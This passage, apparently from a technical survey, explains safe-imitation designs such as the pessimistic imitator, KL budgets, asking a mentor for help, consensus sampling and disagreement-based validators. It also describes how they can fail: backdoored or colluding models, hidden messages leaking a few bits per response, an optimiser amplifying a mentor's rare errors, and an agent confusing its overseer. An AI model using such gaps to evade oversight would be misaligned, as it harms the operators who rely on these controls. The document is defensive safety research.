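Under fairness, events can still become somewhat more likely than they would have been with the demonstrator in charge, because the imitator may take an action itself, or it may ask and the demonstrator may take it. At α = 0.1 with A as the truth, the total probability of stopping is 0.10 + 0.10 × 0.10 = 0.11, whereas the operator alone would stop with probability 0.10. In general, an action is at most 1 + θ times as likely at each step, where θ is the chance of asking.

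The KL bound limits how far these increases can accumulate while the true model stays in the top set. For α below *w*, the total divergence between the two ways events could unfold grows at most in proportion to *t*^(2/3) over *t* steps. A history a thousand times longer can have about a hundred times the divergence, so the average per step falls towards zero, though the total may keep growing. In the comments on *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, the author confirmed that no amount of data brings the bound to zero.

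The theorem on "preserving unlikeliness" concerns particular bad events. Let *p* be the probability of an event within *t* steps when the demonstrator acts throughout. Let *s* be the probability that the event happens when the imitator runs and that the true model also stays in the top set. A step in the proof gives the relationship in its simplest form:

$$p \;\ge\; s\,\exp\!\left(-\left(\frac{t^2 S}{s}\right)^{1/3}\right), \qquad S = \frac{|\mathcal{A}|}{\alpha^3}\left(\frac{24}{w}+12\right)$$

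where |𝒜| is the number of possible actions. As *p* approaches zero, *s* must too, and if *p* is exactly zero then so is *s*. The theorem needs no upper limit on how bad the event would be. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda argue that this matters because people keep truly devastating events very rare, and a rise from one in a billion to 1% should worry designers far more than a rise from 1% to 2%.

The theorem's bound is weak for events that are merely rare. In the operator example, if A is the true model and α = 0.007, the true model has a 99% chance of staying in the top set, and *S* is about 400 million. Over 100 steps, the theorem then gives no useful bound on an event unless its probability under the demonstrator is below about 10⁻⁶⁹⁰⁰. A cruder argument gives a tighter bound. The chance of asking can't exceed 1, so each step at most doubles the probability of an event, and 100 steps multiply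 it by at most 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰. The theorem's bound becomes the tighter of the two only after about 1.2 billion steps.

The imitator probably behaves much better than either limit implies. For instance, when it is certain to ask, the demonstrator makes the choice and no probability changes, yet both arguments allow probabilities to double. A commenter on the announcement asked whether the imitator could keep the risk of catastrophe within a factor slightly above 1 of the demonstrator's. The author thought it could but hadn't proved it, and was 75% confident that the weakness lay in the proof technique rather than the algorithm.

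These large constants don't appear in the containment theorem, which depends only on the true model staying in the top set and compares probabilities one action at a time. It is the more useful result for a designer choosing a base policy. The convergence theorems matter mainly because they show that the imitator doesn't stay safe by asking for help forever.

### A simulated travel agency

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda illustrated the imitator with a simulation of a travel agent who has three clients. When a client wants a restaurant, the agent answers four yes-or-no questions: whether it should have plenty of vegetarian options, a Michelin star, unfamiliar local specialities and an Instagram-friendly look. The answers are random because clients like variety. For each client and question, the agent says yes with probability 1/3, 2/3 or 1. These 12 unknown probabilities, with three possible values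 each, give 3¹² = 531,441 candidate models, one of which is correct.

A client quit if the answers so far were more than 100 times more likely under some other set of four probabilities than under the correct set. A single "no" to a question that should always get a "yes" was enough to make a client quit. Each run lasted 32,768 steps, and a client made a request in an average of three out of every eight steps. The imitator used α = 10⁻¹⁴. If all the models started with equal weight, the chance that the true model would ever leave the top set was at most about one in 190 million.

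Over 20 runs with different random seeds, the imitator asked the travel agent for help an average of about 487 times per run, or on about 4% of the roughly 12,300 requests. No client quit in any of the runs.

A snapshot from step 1,000 of one run shows how cautious the imitator is. For the second client, the true probability of one set of answers was 0.222. The imitator gave it 0.111 because one model in the top set did, though that model's posterior weight was only about one in four million. With a threshold of 10⁻¹⁴, a model's weight has to fall much further before the imitator ignores it.

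The simulation shows that the procedure can run and hand over most of the work, but it was an easy test. The designers knew the true model was on the list, the clients' requests didn't depend on earlier recommendations, and every candidate had the same simple structure. None of the candidates was a twin of the kind in Theorem 1. The simulation also had no reward-maximising agent looking for errors in the imitator.

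## Optimising reward within the imitator's limits and asking for help

An imitator acting alone can at best match the demonstrator. To earn more reward than that, Cohen and colleagues add an optimiser and use the pessimistic imitator as its base policy. The agent looks for the policy π that solves

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[R] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\xi_\alpha) \le b$$

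where *R* is the total reward and *b* is the KL budget. The imitator no longer chooses actions. Its probabilities determine how much of the budget each action uses.

### What half a nat allows

In the machine operator example, disabling the alarm earns the most reward because alarms interrupt production. The designers allow 0.5 nats for the next step.

If they measure divergence from the Bayesian average, the agent can disable the alarm with any probability *s* that satisfies

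$$s\ln\frac{s}{0.0275} + (1-s)\ln\frac{1-s}{0.9725} \;\le\; 0.5$$

The largest such *s* is about 0.30. A limit of half a nat therefore lets the agent be 11 times as likely to disable the alarm as the Bayesian average, even though the operator never disables it if model A is correct. If the designers instead measure the limit from the pessimistic imitator with α = 0.1, the probability of disabling the alarm stays at zero.

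The agent still has some freedom. It can continue every time, which uses 0.22 nats. If the reward favoured stopping, the agent could stop the machine about 47% of the time, compared with the imitator's 10%.

With α = 0.04, the only action left is continuing, which has a probability of 0.5. An agent that always acts must then always continue, which uses ln 2, or about 0.69 nats, and exceeds the budget. More generally, if the imitator's minimum probabilities add up to *S*, always acting uses at least ln(1/*S*) nats, whichever actions the agent prefers. The agent must therefore be able to decline to act, and ideally a human then chooses for it.

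### Scoring a declined action

The designers must decide how much reward a history earns if the agent declines to act partway through. Cohen and colleagues note that any value is possible and mention zero, which encourages the agent to act whenever its budget permits. Because they scale total reward to lie between 0 and 1, zero is as bad as the worst possible outcome.

That rule suits an agent that shuts down when it declines to act, but works less well for one that hands a single decision to a mentor and then carries on. When *S* is 0.5, a lifetime budget of 10 nats lets the agent always act for only 14 steps. If one declined action reduces the whole lifetime's reward to zero, the agent has no reason to do anything well once it has had to ask for help. Subtracting a little reward for each question instead would avoid this.

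The score matters even more if the designers set a fixed price β per nat instead of a budget. For a single decision, acting is then worth

$$\beta \ln \sum_a \xi_\alpha(a)\, e^{\,r(a)/\beta}$$

and the agent asks only if asking scores higher. Suppose continuing earns a reward of 1 and α is 0.04. Acting is worth 1 − 0.69β, so if asking scores 0, the agent always acts at any price below 1.44. The coefficients of around 0.02 that some developers use for language models would never make it ask. If asking scores 0.9, the agent asks at any price above about 0.14. It never disables the alarm in either case, but a low price combined with a score of zero removes the human from decisions that the models disagree about.

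The agent could also keep collecting reward after the mentor acts. Asking is then worth the reward expected from the mentor's choice. An agent that would earn more reward with the alarm disabled might ask repeatedly because the mentor might disable it. This would waste the mentor's time, but the mentor would still make the decision.

### Measuring divergence when the agent can decline

An agent that can decline to act has a semi-distribution as its policy, meaning its action probabilities can sum to less than 1. This complicates the KL limit because the 2024 version of the paper defines divergence as a sum of log ratios over sequences of actions, weighted by the agent's probabilities. For a semi-distribution, that sum can be negative.

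Suppose all the models agree about the operator, and the agent copies the operator but asks for help half the time. Each action is half as likely under the agent as under the imitator, so the log ratio is −0.69. Since the agent acts only half the time, the divergence is −0.35 nats. If the designers applied this sum at every step and let the agent carry on after asking, the total after 100 such steps would be −35 nats, which could offset the divergence from later doing something the operator would almost never do.

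One alternative is to treat asking as an extra action and assign it the imitator's leftover probability. This removes the negative values but creates two other problems. If the models agree completely, asking has zero probability under the imitator, so a single question incurs an infinite penalty. The containment theorem also fails, because the trusted policy never asks, so the imitator no longer underestimates every probability.

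A safer rule charges only for acting. Let *q* be the probability that the agent asks, and let π̂ be its distribution over actions when it does act. The charge for one step is

$$(1-q)\,\sum_a \hat\pi(a)\,\ln\frac{\hat\pi(a)}{\xi_\alpha(a)}$$

The charge is never negative, and asking the mentor adds nothing to it. While the true model is in the top set, the charge is at least as large as the divergence between what actually happens, including the mentor's choices, and what would have happened if the mentor had chosen every action. This is because replacing ξ_α with the mentor's true policy can only lower the charge, and mixing in the mentor's own choices can only bring events closer to that policy. The argument requires that neither the mentor nor the environment reacts to who chose an action.

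The table applies each rule to the step with α = 0.04 and a budget of 0.5 nats.

| How the designers treat asking | Most often the agent can act | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Leave it out of the sum | 88% | Needless questions earn credit |
| Count it as an extra action | 95% | The true divergence can exceed the budget |
| Charge only for acting | 72% | Stricter than necessary |

If model C is correct, an agent that continues 95% of the time and asks for help the rest of the time has a true divergence of 0.58 nats, which is over the budget. If it continues 72% of the time, the true divergence is only 0.29 nats.

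### How many questions the theory allows

With θ again the imitator's probability of asking, *w* the true model's prior weight and |𝒜| the number of actions, Cohen, Hutter and Nanda proved that

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\theta_t^{\,3}\right] \;\le\; \frac{|\mathcal{A}|}{\alpha^3}\left(\frac{24}{w}+12\right)$$

A finite sum of cubes means the asking probability must become small at nearly all later steps, but the number of questions can still grow forever. If the probability at step *t* were 1/√*t*, the cubes would add up to about 2.6, but the agent would ask about 2,000 questions in the first million steps and keep asking after that.

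With 10 actions, *w* = 0.01 and α = 0.001, the bound is about 2.4 × 10¹³. At one step per second, an imitator could ask for help at every step for more than 760,000 years without exceeding it. These settings guarantee only a 90% chance that the true model stays in the top set. Raising this to 99% requires α = 0.0001, which makes the bound a thousand times larger.

In the travel agency simulation, with 17 possible actions, α = 10⁻¹⁴ and equal prior weights, the bound is about 2 × 10⁵⁰, but the imitator asked only about 487 questions per run. The bound shows that asking eventually declines, but it can't be used to estimate how many people a company would have to employ to answer questions.

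Cohen, Hutter and Nanda call the dependence on the cube of α unfortunate and don't know whether it can be improved. Since α has to be smaller than *w*, the bound grows at least as fast as the fourth power of 1/*w*. As a partial remedy, they suggest letting the demonstrator choose every action for a while and then using the posterior weights as the new prior. If this raised the true model's weight from 0.01 to 0.5, α could rise to 0.05 with the same 90% guarantee, and the bound would fall to 4.8 million. The remedy works well if many wrong models make bad predictions early on, but it works badly if only one wrong model fails at each step, because the true model then gains very little weight each time.

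The theorem covers the imitator acting by itself, but an optimiser may ask for help less often. In the example with α = 0.04, the imitator asks half the time, while an optimiser penalised only for acting can reduce this to 28%. The proof relies on questions to resolve disagreements between models. If the optimiser's probability of asking is always at least some fixed fraction of the imitator's, the same argument appears to work with a proportionally larger bound. But if the penalty is so low that the optimiser never asks, the models can disagree indefinitely.

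### Asking when a situation is unfamiliar

An agent can also decide when to ask without keeping a posterior over models. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies an agent that asks when its situation is too different from those in which it has seen the mentor act. The agent's action at each step has some probability of avoiding catastrophe, meaning any irreparable harm, and the product of these probabilities is its overall chance of avoiding catastrophe. The agent never observes the probabilities and learns only from the mentor's answers.

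They assume *local generalisation*, meaning that an action the mentor takes in one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one. Formally, using the mentor's action from situation *x*′ in situation *x* changes the chance of avoiding catastrophe by at most a constant *L* times the distance between the two situations. Without some such assumption, a single deviation from the mentor could be fatal, and no agent could learn to avoid mistakes entirely.

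Local generalisation alone is not enough to avoid catastrophe. Plaut, Zhu and Russell proved that if the share of steps on which an agent asks for help falls towards zero, then in the worst case it is almost certain to cause a catastrophe eventually, even with a perfectly safe mentor. Their proof divides situations into many small sections. In each section, one of two actions is perfectly safe and the other is slightly risky, and knowing the safe action in one section does not help the agent identify it in the others.

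Suppose there are 10,000 sections, *L* is 1, and the agent asks 1,000 questions over a million steps. It asks no questions in at least 90% of the sections, so it has to guess there and is wrong about half the time. A wrong guess carries an average 1 in 40,000 risk of catastrophe. The agent makes about 450,000 wrong guesses, so its chance of avoiding catastrophe is roughly 1 in 77,000, whereas the mentor would certainly have avoided it.

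The result becomes positive if the mentor's policy belongs to a known class of rules that is simple enough to learn, such as "stop the machine above a certain temperature", where only the temperature is unknown. The usual measure of simplicity is *VC dimension*, the size of the largest set of situations for which every way of assigning one of two actions to each situation matches some rule in the class. If the VC dimension is finite and the environment doesn't concentrate on a few awkward situations, the agent's extra risk of catastrophe and its rate of asking both fall to zero as the task gets longer. If the class has finite *Littlestone dimension*, a stricter measure, this holds even when an adversary chooses every situation.

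The agent that achieves this has two parts:

- A learning algorithm proposes actions by giving more weight to rules that agree with the mentor's past answers. It occasionally asks a question at random to keep learning.
- Before the agent acts, it checks whether the mentor has taken the proposed action in a sufficiently similar situation. If not, it asks.

The learning algorithm keeps the number of mistakes low, and the similarity check limits the harm that each mistake can do.

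*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extended the result to reward. Its agent's rate of asking falls faster than in the earlier paper, but the bound on its extra risk of catastrophe shrinks slightly more slowly. If the agent acts for *T* steps and each situation is described by *n* numbers, the share of steps on which it asks for help and the extra risk of catastrophe both shrink roughly in proportion to *T* to the power −1/(2*n* + 2). For *n* = 1 and 100 million steps, ignoring constants and logarithms, the agent would ask about a million questions and make about 100 mistakes. Each mistake would add a risk of about 1 in 10,000, for a total of about 1%.

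These rates get much worse as situations become more complicated. With *n* = 10, the same formula gives 10⁴⁴ steps to bring the rate of asking down to 1%. The agent has to ask about every region of an *n*-dimensional space, and the number of regions grows exponentially with *n*. Plaut and colleagues expect an initial set of recorded examples to help considerably, because their agent starts with none.

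Plaut and colleagues' reward result covers environments that never reset and may contain traps. For example, one action might lead to high reward forever and another to low reward forever, with nothing to distinguish them in advance. They compare their agent with a mentor who started from the same place and may have chosen the high-reward action, and the agent's average shortfall in reward relative to that mentor still goes to zero. Some earlier theories would count an agent stuck with low reward as successful, because it does as well as anyone could from there.

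The proof relies on the agent never observing the risks it is trying to avoid. The agent therefore behaves the same whatever those risks are, so the safety guarantee covers every possibility consistent with local generalisation. One possibility is that the "catastrophe" is ending up in worse states than the mentor would have reached. An agent that avoids every such catastrophe must reach states almost as good as the mentor's.

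This is a strong result for cautious imitation, but the agent doesn't try to outperform the mentor and ignores any reward it could observe. The pessimistic imitator tolerates random behaviour, whereas this agent assumes that the mentor always takes the same action in the same situation. In return, it needs neither a prior weight for the true policy nor a choice of α.

### Outperforming the mentor

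*Delegative reinforcement learning*, which Kosoy introduced in 2019, aims for the best possible reward. The agent can delegate an action to the mentor. According to Plaut and colleagues, the agent's average reward approaches the optimum if the mentor takes only safe actions and has some chance of taking the best one. The mentor can therefore be quite unskilled. A chess coach who plays the best move only 1% of the time would be good enough if they never did anything unsafe.

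This limits the agent to actions the mentor might take but doesn't limit how much more often than the mentor it takes them. A KL budget is stricter. If the mentor takes an action 1% of the time, making the agent certain to take it uses 4.6 nats, so a lifetime budget of 10 nats allows only two such decisions. But a KL budget can still provide some protection if the mentor occasionally acts unsafely, whereas Kosoy's guarantee requires every action the mentor takes to be safe.

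Kosoy's result also assumes that the numbers of states and hypotheses are finite, and the agent computes a Bayesian posterior over the hypotheses. The guaranteed limit on lost reward grows in proportion to the number of states. Plaut and colleagues point out that an agent could eventually ask about every state if there were finitely many, whereas an agent in the real world may never see exactly the same state twice.

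An agent can also use the reward it expects to decide when to ask for help. Ebtekar and Cohen hand control to a safe mentor whenever the agent's predicted value falls below a fixed threshold. Their agent learns to do nearly as well as its best mentor, using mentor-guided exploration that becomes rarer over time. They also prove that no simple event that a program can check happens under the optimiser's control before it has happened under a mentor's. This result addresses the waiting strategy behind Theorem 1.

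### When the human can't help

The theorems assume that help is instantaneous, always available and as good as the mentor's ordinary behaviour. None of these papers tested whether people can provide such help in a real deployment.

Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that the continuing need for human oversight may be a significant drawback. Oversight is also hard to schedule, because the models tend to disagree when something new happens. A firm might go months without a question and then get dozens during a power cut at night. If no mentor answers, the agent can stop, an approach that Goel, Pei and Wang study in *Learning When to Stop*, but stopping also has consequences.

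*A slow mentor.* A car or other machine keeps going while its operator reads the question, so the designers need a default action for the waiting period. They should treat that default as an action the mentor might or might not approve of. Frequent interruptions also tire the mentor. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda describe a 2021 experiment by Hoque and colleagues in which an imitator grouped its questions. It started asking when its estimated error rose above one threshold and continued until the estimate fell below a lower one. The demonstrator answered more questions overall but in fewer sessions.

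All the guarantees are relative to the mentor, so an agent that faithfully follows a careless mentor can satisfy them and still cause harm. An optimiser can also make the mentor's mistakes more common. If the mentor makes some profitable error once in a thousand decisions, the true model gives it a probability of 0.001, and a budget of 7 nats is enough to make it certain. Plaut, Zhu and Russell argue that a high-stakes application needs a mentor who is almost always safe, and suggest that if no such person exists, it may be better not to build the application.

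*The mentor may not understand the situation.* The imitator asks the mentor to choose an action rather than judge a plan the agent has proposed, which gives the agent less opportunity to argue for a bad plan. But the agent's earlier actions may have created a situation that the mentor would never have got into. Suppose the agent has reorganised half of a firm's accounts through a series of individually plausible steps and then asks the owner what to do next. The owner may make a bad choice that is allowed by the guarantee, which compares the outcome with what the same confused owner would have done. An owner who answers one question a week may also know less about the accounts than one who manages them every day, which would break the assumption that the mentor acts the same way whoever made the previous choices.

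The agent also has to recognise when it needs help. Plaut and colleagues assume that it can measure exactly how far a new situation is from the earlier ones, which they compare to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs. Building such a detector remains an open problem. In their example, the agent has seen the mentor deal with a 3-millimetre spot on an X-ray and now sees one of 3.1 millimetres. Normally the two carry similar risks. But if the risk of cancer rose sharply above 3 millimetres, the agent's measure of distance would have to place them far apart, or the agent would treat the new patient as a familiar case and not ask for help.

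## Approximating the method with a small number of real models

No computer can run the pessimistic imitator on a realistic set of candidate models. Cohen and colleagues call a practical approximation an open question and hope that industry will make a major effort to build one. The obvious substitute is an *ensemble*, a handful of trained imitators used in place of the top set. Cohen and colleagues think this may be a step in the right direction, but where catastrophe is possible, they are reluctant to endorse it without "a strong argument that the ensemble covers all the relevant modes" of the posterior. A mode is a cluster of similar explanations of the data.

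### What an ensemble has to cover

The containment theorem works because the imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the trusted policy does. An ensemble can achieve this without including the true model. For every action, the ensemble needs at least one member that meets this condition, and different members can meet it for different actions.

Suppose the ensemble for the firm that pays invoices is missing a relevant explanation. It contains a model in which the owner pays everything and one in which the owner tosses a coin, but none in which the owner makes an exception for strangers who want money in advance. The lowest probability that any model assigns to paying the stranger is then 0.5, so an agent that always pays diverges from that model by only 0.69 nats. Adding ten more models in which the owner always pays strangers would change neither number.

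Neural networks normally give every action some positive probability, so an ensemble of them can't produce the theory's infinite penalty for a forbidden action. It can still make the action use up a lot of the budget. If the most sceptical member gives the action a probability of one in a million, for example, an agent can take it by using 13.8 nats of the budget.

Researchers used disagreement within an ensemble as a warning sign well before this theory. In EnsembleDAgger, a 2019 imitation learning method by Menda and colleagues, an expert took over when several networks trained on the same demonstrations disagreed too much. The method had no counterpart to the containment theorem.

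### Consensus sampling

Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, give a guarantee for a fixed number of real models. They assume that at least *s* of the *k* models are safe, without knowing which ones, and that a computer can calculate the probability each model gives to any output. An output here is a complete response, such as a program or an image. The algorithm works as follows:

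1. Pick one of the *k* models at random and draw an output from it.
2. Calculate the probability that each model gives to this output.
3. Accept the output with probability equal to the average of the *s* smallest of these probabilities, divided by the average of all *k*.
4. If the output is rejected, start again. After *R* rejections, abstain.

On a single attempt, the chance of drawing a given output is the average of its *k* probabilities. Multiplying by the chance of acceptance cancels that average and leaves the average of the *s* smallest probabilities. With up to *R* attempts, the chance of producing that output is at most *R* times that second average. The total risk from any set of harmful outputs is therefore at most *R* times the average risk of the *s* safest models. Nobody has to define harm in advance, which matters for dangers that inspection can't reliably find, such as hidden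 messages and planted security flaws.

Suppose three models can each write one of three versions of a program, and someone has tampered with the third model.

| | Clean version A | Clean version B | Version with a backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.000001 |
| Model 2 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.000001 |
| Model 3 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.90 |
| Average of all three | 0.333 | 0.367 | 0.300 |
| Average of the two smallest | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.000001 |
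| Chance of acceptance once drawn | 60% | 55% | 0.0003% |

Using a randomly chosen model would produce the backdoor 30% of the time. With *s* = 2 and *R* = 10, consensus sampling produces it about 2.5 times in a million, within the guaranteed limit of 10 in a million. Each attempt succeeds with probability 0.4, so the algorithm abstains in 0.6% of cases.

Setting *s* = 1 gives the pessimistic imitator's minimum rule, applied to whole outputs. With one attempt, the only difference is that the algorithm abstains where the imitator would ask for help. Allowing more attempts raises every output's probability by the same factor. With unlimited attempts, these probabilities would sum to 1, which gives the rule that Vyas, Kakade and Barak had used to combine two models in *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models* (2023).

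In the example with *s* = 1, the algorithm abstains 90% of the time after one attempt and 35% after ten. Clean version B never appears, because the tampered model gives it zero probability. A single bad model can block good outputs, but it can't make the algorithm output a harmful one. Kalai and colleagues bound the abstention rate only when a majority of the models are safe and overlap with one another.

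The extra attempts also weaken the KL limit. If at least one model never overestimates the trusted policy, an agent within *b* nats of a consensus sampler with *s* = 1 is within *b* + ln *R* nats of the trusted policy. For *R* = 10, the extra attempts add at most about 2.3 nats per output.

### Overlap and repeated use

The guarantee is only as good as the safest models. If all of them produce something harmful in response to a prompt, so will the algorithm, and some prompts that defeat safety training work on many models at once. Kalai (2025), in a talk also called *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, estimated that the chance of getting round a current model's safeguards is perhaps 5%, and pointed out that a guarantee of at most ten times that risk is not very useful. The method suits harms that a sound model would almost never cause by accident.

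Low overlap is a more common problem. Two good models may write equally good essays and still assign very low probabilities to each other's essays, because small differences in wording multiply over hundreds of words. Kalai and colleagues note that this happens even when the models are trained in the same way. They suggest, but have not tested, steering the models towards a shared reference, such as a small model that nobody expects to plant hidden flaws. Larger models could give the small model short hints and then check its answer.

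The guarantee also covers one response at a time. Kalai and colleagues proved that unsafe models can hide at most log₂(*R* + 1) bits of information in a response, or about 3.5 bits for *R* = 10. Over 1,000 responses, that limit rises to about 430 bytes, enough for a password or a short set of instructions. *Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (Aloni Cohen, 2025) shows that a model can satisfy a closely related copyright guarantee on every prompt and still let a user recover training data word for word, a few bits at a time, through a fixed series of prompts. As with a KL budget, the limit has to cover the total across all responses.

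### A version that never abstains

Cui, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI*, criticise consensus sampling for abstaining too often and for being vulnerable to unsafe models that work together. Unsafe models can make the algorithm reject good responses by giving them very low probabilities. Their amended algorithm, Reliable Consensus Sampling, always returns a response. After *R* rejections, it shortlists the rejected responses that had the best chances of acceptance, adds up the *k* − *s* largest model probabilities for each, and returns the one with the highest total.

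This adds a term to the risk, equal to the original algorithm's chance of abstaining times the chance that the new step picks something harmful. Cui and colleagues treat the term as negligible because the chance of abstaining shrinks exponentially as *R* grows. It does shrink this way for a fixed amount of overlap, but with long outputs the overlap may be so small that no practical *R* makes the term negligible.

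Suppose three models have no outputs in common and *s* = 2. The original algorithm always abstains. The amended one picks the shortlisted response with the highest probability under any single model, even though every response had zero chance of acceptance. An unsafe model can exploit this by giving all its probability to one harmful response.

The experiments in *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* simulated groups of safe and unsafe models, using probabilities from small Qwen models on harmful requests. The main measure was the "safe rate", the share of cases in which the final response came from a safe model, so abstaining counted against the original algorithm. The last two columns below give the share of cases in which a response came from an unsafe model.

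| Setting | Safe rate, original | Safe rate, amended | Abstentions, original | From an unsafe model, original | From an unsafe model, amended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe models in the minority | 20.4% | 82.9% | 71.8% | 7.8% | 17.1% |
| Half the models unsafe | 15.8% | 81.5% | 72.5% | 11.7% | 18.5% |
| Unsafe models colluding | 1.5% | 67.9% | 83.0% | 15.6% | 32.1% |

The amended algorithm is far more useful when an answer is always needed, but in two of the three settings it returns an unsafe model's response about twice as often as the original rule does. A response's origin is only a rough guide to its safety, because an unsafe model can write something harmless that the safe models would have written too. The original rule is a better fit for an agent that can ask a mentor, because abstaining is acceptable for such an agent.

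### Minima over tokens and over whole outputs

In a language model, the pessimistic imitator would take a minimum at every token, whereas consensus sampling compares whole outputs. Suppose one imitator gives the two words of a reply probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and another gives them 0.1 and 0.9. Both give the whole reply a probability of 0.09, so the minimum for the whole reply is 0.09. The minimum for each word is 0.1, so the per-token rule gives the reply a probability of 0.01.

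The per-token rule is never looser than the whole-output rule, and it can catch errors that the whole-output rule misses. For example, if the trusted person would use each word of a two-word reply with probability 0.1, the reply's true probability is 0.01. If one imitator overestimates only the first word's probability ninefold, and another overestimates only the second's ninefold, the whole-output minimum is 0.09, while the per-token minima multiply to the correct 0.01. However, the per-token rule makes the agent decline to act much more often. If the per-token minima sum to 0.9 at every step, the imitator has only about a 1 in 38,000 chance of writing 100 tokens without asking for help.

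Rescaling the minima to sum to 1 at each token, to avoid this, would multiply the output's probability by 38,000 over those 100 tokens. The imitator could then overestimate the trusted policy's probability by that factor, and the measured divergence could understate an agent's divergence from the trusted policy by up to 10.5 nats.

Rescaling at each token also distorts ordinary text. In *Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo*, Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026) combined GPT-2's continuations of "My favorite physicist is" and "My favorite author is" by multiplying their probabilities. Multiplying and rescaling at every token gave too much weight to bland phrases such as "a great guy", since each word is plausible after both prompts. Multiplying the probabilities of complete answers favoured names such as Carl Sagan. The correlation with GPT-2's own probabilities for "My favorite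 physicist and author is" was 0.96 for complete answers and only 0.09 for the token-by-token version.

Sampling directly from a whole-output ensemble is usually impractical because it requires summing over too many possible outputs. Chan and colleagues approximate this sampling by writing several drafts in parallel. As the drafts grow, the program weights them by how well they fit the ensemble and replaces weak drafts with copies of stronger ones. The result approaches the exact ensemble as the number of drafts increases.

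Chan and colleagues compared several ways of combining probabilities from pairs of models or prompts, using ten drafts, on five tasks that included school mathematics and database queries. The minimum performed best overall. Averaging did worse, as theory predicts, since the expected accuracy of an average can't exceed that of its best member. Taking the minimum can therefore improve quality as well as safety, at least on tasks where two models are good in different ways. But Chan and colleagues measured accuracy, and ten drafts are far too few to estimate the probability of a rare disaster. Their method also rescales the final probabilities, so it lacks the pessimistic imitator's guarantee.

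Checking whole outputs works for a program that nobody has run yet, but an agent that sends emails or moves machinery has to check throughout the task whether its models agree.

### Stopping at the first disagreement

Goel and colleagues show how a few comparisons can be enough for an agent that acts step by step. Their algorithm, SeqRejectron, starts with all the policies in a given class that match every recorded demonstration. It picks one of these to act and a few others as *validators*. The agent continues while every validator would take the same action and stops at the first disagreement.

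The difficulty is choosing a few validators that will object in time, whichever of the remaining policies is the expert's. To do this, the algorithm needs recordings of the expert in the new environment, but they don't have to include the expert's actions. For instance, dashcam footage from another city shows where good drivers end up without recording how they steered.

To see why few validators are needed, suppose the expert's policy and *K* validators are all drawn at random from the same collection of policies. On any recording, each of these *K* + 1 policies is equally likely to be the first to depart from the acting policy, so the chance that the expert's policy departs before all the validators is at most 1/(*K* + 1). A standard theorem about two-player games shows that validators can be chosen at random in a way that gives the same bound for every policy consistent with the demonstrations.

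If the designers will accept the agent going too far on a fraction ρ of the recordings, they need about 1/ρ validators. For a tolerance of 1%, that is about 100 validators, however many policies, situations or steps there are. The full algorithm draws several sets of validators this size to make the result more reliable, and the data it needs grows with the logarithm of the number of candidate policies.

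By the same rule, a tolerance of one in a billion would require a billion validators, so the method can't protect against very rare disasters as the pessimistic imitator does in theory. It also assumes that an expert has already worked in the new environment. The recordings show only where the expert went, and a reward-maximising agent may go somewhere else. The recordings also can't include an event that has never happened.

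If the expert's behaviour is partly random, small differences between policies are normal. So for each validator, the agent adds up the differences between the acting policy's probabilities and the validator's, and it stops when any total passes a threshold. The theory for this version needs much more data, and Goel and colleagues know of no efficient way to choose the validators exactly.

"Don't do anything I mightn't do" tested a simplified form of the method in the game LunarLander, with 30 demonstrations in still air and 30 recordings in wind that left out the actions. The validators were three policies from a sampled pool that roughly fitted the demonstrations, chosen because they disagreed most with the acting policy on the windy recordings. As the threshold rose, the agent soon almost stopped handing over control in still air, but in wind it kept doing so up to much higher thresholds.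 Extra validators made it hand over more often, though the effect quickly levelled off. Three may have been nearly enough, or further policies from the same pool may have had little new to add.

### Models that make the same mistakes

If five imitators each had an independent 10% chance of overestimating some dangerous action, all five would do so only once in 100,000 cases. If half of each imitator's errors came from a cause that affected all of them, such as a gap in shared training data, they would all do so at least 5% of the time, even if more imitators were added.

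Measurements of language models suggest that shared causes are common. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) studied more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had guessed at random. On another set, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company or with the same architecture shared more errors, but so did more accurate models, even when they had neither in common. An ensemble may therefore become less diverse as its members improve.

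Forecasting shows a similar pattern. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions about future events and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. The typical figure for human forecasters is 0.1 to 0.3.

These results are worst for methods that rely on a majority. The minimum rule needs only one member to object, so the important figure is how often every model fails. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), all 15 models were wrong on 1.6% of the questions. A vote among them was right 84.3% of the time, less often than the best single model at 90.5%.

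Using all 15 models instead of only the best one cut the rate of complete failure from 9.5% to 1.6%, a factor of six. If the other 14 had each been wrong on half the questions, independently of the rest, the rate would have fallen to about 0.0006%. Answering legal questions is only loosely similar to predicting a demonstrator, but the difference between 1.6% and 0.0006% gives some idea of how much protection shared errors can remove.

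Training members on different data helps if the designers know where the errors come from. Vyas, Kakade and Barak wanted to stop a model from reproducing copyrighted works, so they split the training data in two and trained a model on each half. In their example, each model recites a memorised work half the time. The other model has never seen that work and gives it almost no probability, so taking the minimum of the two models' probabilities removes it.

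The same split would not help with the stranger's invoice. Neither half of the owner's records contains a request for payment in advance, so both models may extend the owner's habit of paying to this invoice. A more promising approach is to search for models that fit the demonstrations but disagree with each other elsewhere, as Goel and colleagues did for their validators. Designers could test these models by removing one kind of refusal from all their training data and checking whether any model still gives the refused action a low probability.

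## Applying caution to the agent's model of its environment

An agent can be cautious about the effects of its actions, as well as about what the mentor would do. Cohen and Hutter published a design for such an agent in July 2020, two years before the pessimistic imitator. Their agent maximises reward but judges each plan by the worst result that any credible model of the environment predicts.

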